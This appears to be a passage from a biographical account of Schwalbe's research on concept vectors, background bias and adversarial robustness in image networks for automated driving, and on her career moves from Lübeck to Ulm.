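In her thesis, Schwalbe had averaged the vectors from several training runs because single runs could produce different results. For *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, she and three other researchers measured this variation in six networks, three that detect objects and three that classify whole pictures. They trained each vector 15 times and calculated its consistency, which is the average cosine similarity between the runs, and its separability, which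 is how well it distinguishes the concept from other concepts. Stability is the product of the two, so it is high only when both are high.

Stability depended heavily on the shape of the vector. In one layer of the SSD detector, vectors with a weight for every filter at every position in the image had a consistency of 0.580 and a separability of 0.891, giving a stability of 0.517, the product of the two. When the researchers averaged over all positions, leaving one weight per filter, stability rose to 0.909 (consistency 0.945, separability 0.962). When they averaged over the filters instead, it fell to 0.307.

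One weight per filter gave the highest peak stability in all six networks, between 0.876 and 0.915. Net2Vec also uses one weight per filter, so the result supports the choice Schwalbe had made for her thesis. The researchers recommended at least 60 example pictures for each concept.

They also adapted TCAV to object detectors, including a way to examine missed objects. A detector proposes many boxes and discards those with low confidence. To investigate a missed person, an engineer can find the discarded box that fits the person best and calculate whether more of a concept, such as "head", would have raised the box's score for "person". This partly fills a gap in the thesis, where a good concept score did not show that later layers used the concept.

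The study won the Best Industry Paper Award at the first World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence, according to Schwalbe's list of publications. Its test pictures were quite artificial. For the detectors, the researchers pasted patches showing heads, legs and torsos onto random noise, and a leg is much easier to tell apart from noise than from a street. A stable vector can also be wrong, because if something else always accompanies the concept in the training pictures, every run may learn to detect that instead.

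The same four researchers then compared what different networks learn. In *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023), they searched three detectors for recurring patterns and checked whether these patterns marked the same regions of a picture. On photographs of celebrities' faces, they found layers in which all five patterns matched one to one: hair, upper face, lower face, neck and background. On more varied photographs of people, they could match legs, heads and background, but some patterns had no counterpart or no clear meaning. Similar concepts tended to appear at a similar relative depth, regardless of how many layers the network had.

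This matters for safety because a manufacturer may want a second network as a backup, and if both networks rely on the same concepts, they may miss the same pedestrians. But all three detectors were trained on the same dataset, MS COCO, so the experiment cannot show how much of the similarity came from the shared data.

### Lübeck and chAI

At Lübeck, Schwalbe joined Diedrich Wolter's Hybrid AI group as a postdoctoral researcher, aiming to complete a habilitation, the traditional German qualification for a professorship. The group combines machine learning with symbolic AI, in which programs reason with explicit facts and rules.

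She taught a master's course on the foundations of machine learning and data science in the summers of 2024 and 2025, and a bachelor's course on web and data science in the following winters. In her first summer she also ran a seminar on explaining DNNs, and another with Wolter on natural language processing. On September 30, 2024, she spoke at Schleswig-Holstein's state conference on AI in Kiel. The title of her talk translates as "Explainable AI: Why We Need It and How We Get There".

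That month she had become leader of her own junior research group, Correctable Hybrid Artificial Intelligence (chAI), which the federal research ministry funds under the code 01IS24058. The University of Lübeck's *We Plan to Grow! Exciting Opportunities Ahead in Hybrid Artificial Intelligence*, a call for doctoral candidates from before the ministry had approved the money, gives August 2027 as the group's planned end date.

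According to the University of Lübeck's *Junior Research Group Correctable Hybrid Artificial Intelligence (chAI)*, the group works on rules such as "If the light is red, stop" and "A head belongs to a person". It aims to develop ways to verify such rules, correct them in a trained network, and build them in from the start.

It planned three doctoral projects. One continues Schwalbe's thesis by looking for concepts in a network's intermediate outputs. Another investigates where among a network's connections a traffic rule might be stored, and how to insert one. The last combines networks with conventional programs, for example by using a network to translate spoken or written instructions for a robot's planning software.

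Some of this programme appears in a review from the same month, *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024). Schwalbe co-wrote it with Mikriukov, Wolter, and Jae Hee Lee and Stefan Wermter of the University of Hamburg. They discuss which concepts to explain, how to represent them, and how to control them. For control, they borrow ideas from knowledge representation, the branch of AI that stores facts and rules in a form computers can reason with.

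### What concept vectors learn from the background

The quality of a concept vector depends on the pictures used to train it. If nearly all the pictures of foxes show vegetation behind the animal, training produces a vector that distinguishes foxes from vegetation. It may then be bad at distinguishing foxes from an engine room or a road, and an engineer who tests it on similar pictures will not notice.

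Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) tested how common this problem is in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*. Their coauthors included Mert Keser and Alois Knoll of the Technical University of Munich and Matthias Rottmann of the University of Wuppertal. They trained concept vectors for seven networks, using 20 concepts from the Pascal VOC collection and 50 from ImageNetS50, all whole objects such as "car" or "red fox". They also cut the objects out of the test pictures and pasted them onto photographs of other places.

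The table shows some of their results for Net2Vec. Each number is the percentage change in IoU compared with the same concept on random backgrounds, averaged over the seven networks.

| Concept | Machinery | Indoors | Road | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | −6.9 | −1.7 | −2.3 | +1.1 |
| Car | −27.5 | −17.8 | −6.8 | +10.9 |
| Street sign | −19.7 | −12.9 | −9.7 | +9.5 |
| Red fox | −15.4 | −10.0 | −0.9 | +3.5 |
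| Horse | −15.1 | −12.5 | −0.1 | +8.0 |
| Cat | −0.3 | +8.4 | +2.1 | −1.9 |

The background clearly matters. Schwalbe and her coauthors were most alarmed by the road backgrounds, and their conclusion uses wild animals on roads as its example. Their numbers hardly support that example. With Net2Vec, the scores for foxes, horses, cows, sheep and wild boar on roads were within about 1% of the average. The scores for cars and street signs dropped much more, which is more worrying because a car will encounter these on roads.

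They also suspect that the vectors link foxes with fields, since an animal should be harder to pick out among plants. But cars, chairs and boats all gain more on fields than foxes do. A simpler explanation is that fields are plain and machinery is cluttered, which would affect almost any object. Cats are better evidence of a learned association, because their score rises indoors, where most other objects score lower.

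Faulty labels may explain a few of the results. A garden photograph already contains plants, so a vector that correctly marks them loses points when the test counts only the pasted pot plant. The researchers removed backgrounds in which another network recognised the concept, but this filter was imperfect. Without the filter, the trends were the same but the scores were lower.

As a remedy, they gave the training pictures random backgrounds too, using single photographs, mosaics of several photographs, and computer-generated scenes. The new vectors did clearly better than the old ones on unfamiliar backgrounds and lost little or nothing on ordinary pictures. Mosaics were not clearly better than single photographs. One new background per training picture was enough, so an engineer could add this step with little extra work.

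Retraining also helps a safety engineer find out whether a weakness lies in the network itself. If a vector improves with random backgrounds, the weakness came at least partly from the pictures that defined the concept. This seems true of cows, dogs and dining tables, among others. A weakness that remains may come from the network.

The researchers also tested an alternative to Net2Vec from *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023). With this method, an engineer trains a separate vector for each picture and can then average them. In the late layers, the averaged vectors had a mean IoU of 0.48, compared with 0.45 for Net2Vec. They also depended on the background, slightly more than Net2Vec's vectors did.

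These findings weaken some of the evidence in Schwalbe's thesis. Her monitor for missed pedestrians relied on Net2Vec models she had trained on photographs with their natural backgrounds, so some of these models may work less well in unusual surroundings. The new study did not cover body parts or repeat the monitor experiment, and "person" was among the less affected concepts. It also did not test whether a biased concept vector predicts an error by the network. Until somebody does, a poor score justifies investigating a network but does not prove that it is unsafe.

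Schwalbe has also worked with Keser, Knoll and Rottmann on recognising unfamiliar driving scenes, one of the on-road safeguards in her safety argument. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares large, pretrained image models for this task. Their performance differed greatly; in one set of tests, Grounding DINO scored up to 0.99 out of 1, while the largest version of DINOv2 reached at most 0.72.

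### From attacks to corrections

An adversarial attack changes a picture slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer. Researchers had mostly studied the effect on the answer. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Mikriukov, Schwalbe, Bade and Franz Motzkus of Continental looked at what happens inside the network. They ran four known attack methods on five image classifiers, using pictures from eight classes such as "taxi", "zebra" and "banana".

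The disturbance was small in the early layers and grew rapidly in the later ones. It changed which concepts the network used and how much each one mattered, and strong attacks replaced some concepts with patterns with no recognisable meaning. Much of the disturbance lay along a few directions in the network's internal outputs, which depended mainly on the wrong answer the attacker wanted. Attacks meant to produce "taxi" pushed these outputs in similar directions whether the picture showed a fruit, an animal or another vehicle.

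The researchers suggested that a defender might use this regularity by watching for those directions or trying to remove them, but they didn't test either approach. They also considered only attackers who have full access to the network and want it to give a particular wrong answer.

Schwalbe co-wrote a 2025 review of defences from the car industry's viewpoint, with Aidmar Wainakh as first author. Her publication list at Lübeck also includes a 2024 study with Pallavi Mitra and Nadja Klein on networks shrunk by removing weights, which engineers might do to fit a network into a car's computer. The study examined whether such networks still handle degraded pictures and report sensible confidence levels.

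Engineers can also make a network more robust by retraining it on attacked pictures with the correct labels. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, combined this with rules of the kind Schwalbe used in her thesis. Raik Dankworth belongs to Wolter's group, and his co-authors Felix Mächtle and Thomas Eisenbarth work on IT security at Lübeck.

One example of a rule is "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". An ordinary attack on a stop sign succeeds if the network gives any other answer. To break the rule, the altered picture must also register as red and octagonal in the concept models. Fewer combinations of outputs meet this condition, and each one is a contradiction in what the network has learned. In her thesis, Schwalbe had suggested retraining a detector to break fewer rules. This experiment tried a version of that idea on simpler networks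 that classify digits and traffic signs.

In the most relevant test, Dankworth and his coauthors pasted small coloured rectangles, different for each class, into the traffic-sign pictures to give the networks a shortcut. They then retrained the networks with ordinary attacks or with rule-breaking ones. As a control, they used pictures altered to make the networks follow the rules more closely. The table gives the F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

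| Network | Before retraining | Ordinary attacks | Rule-breaking attacks | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

Dankworth and colleagues conclude that rule-breaking attacks remove such shortcuts better than ordinary attacks do. The rule-breaking attacks did score better, but by at most two percentage points, and for ResNet-8 the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Nearly all the improvement came from retraining on altered pictures of any kind, including the control.

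The method also gave less protection against ordinary attacks. On the traffic signs without rectangles, the Vision Transformer scored 0.866 against these attacks after training on them, but only 0.689 after training on rule-breaking ones. In another test, a language model was trained to find memory errors in program code. Rule-based retraining raised its F1 score from 0.569 to 0.587, again less than the variation between runs, while ordinary retraining lowered it to 0.423. The rules did no harm in that test, but the evidence that they correct a network's reasoning is still weak.

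### Ulm

Ulm University was advertising its junior professorship by February 2025, more than a year before Schwalbe took it up. The advertised research topics closely match hers and include explaining black-box models, extracting knowledge from AI systems, and neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. The university also hoped for a link to KEMAI, its research training centre for explainable AI in medicine. Medicine would be a new direction for Schwalbe, whose experiments have mostly concerned road traffic and everyday photographs.

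On her homepage, Schwalbe calls herself a "tenured Juniorprofessor". The post that Ulm University advertised normally lasts six years, and the university offers the permanent W3 professorship only if it evaluates the holder's work positively. Unless she negotiated different terms, "tenure-track" would be more accurate.

Her teaching at Ulm includes a lecture course on explainable AI. She still leads chAI, but it is unclear whether the group has moved with her. The October 2026 paper with Dankworth lists her address as Lübeck.
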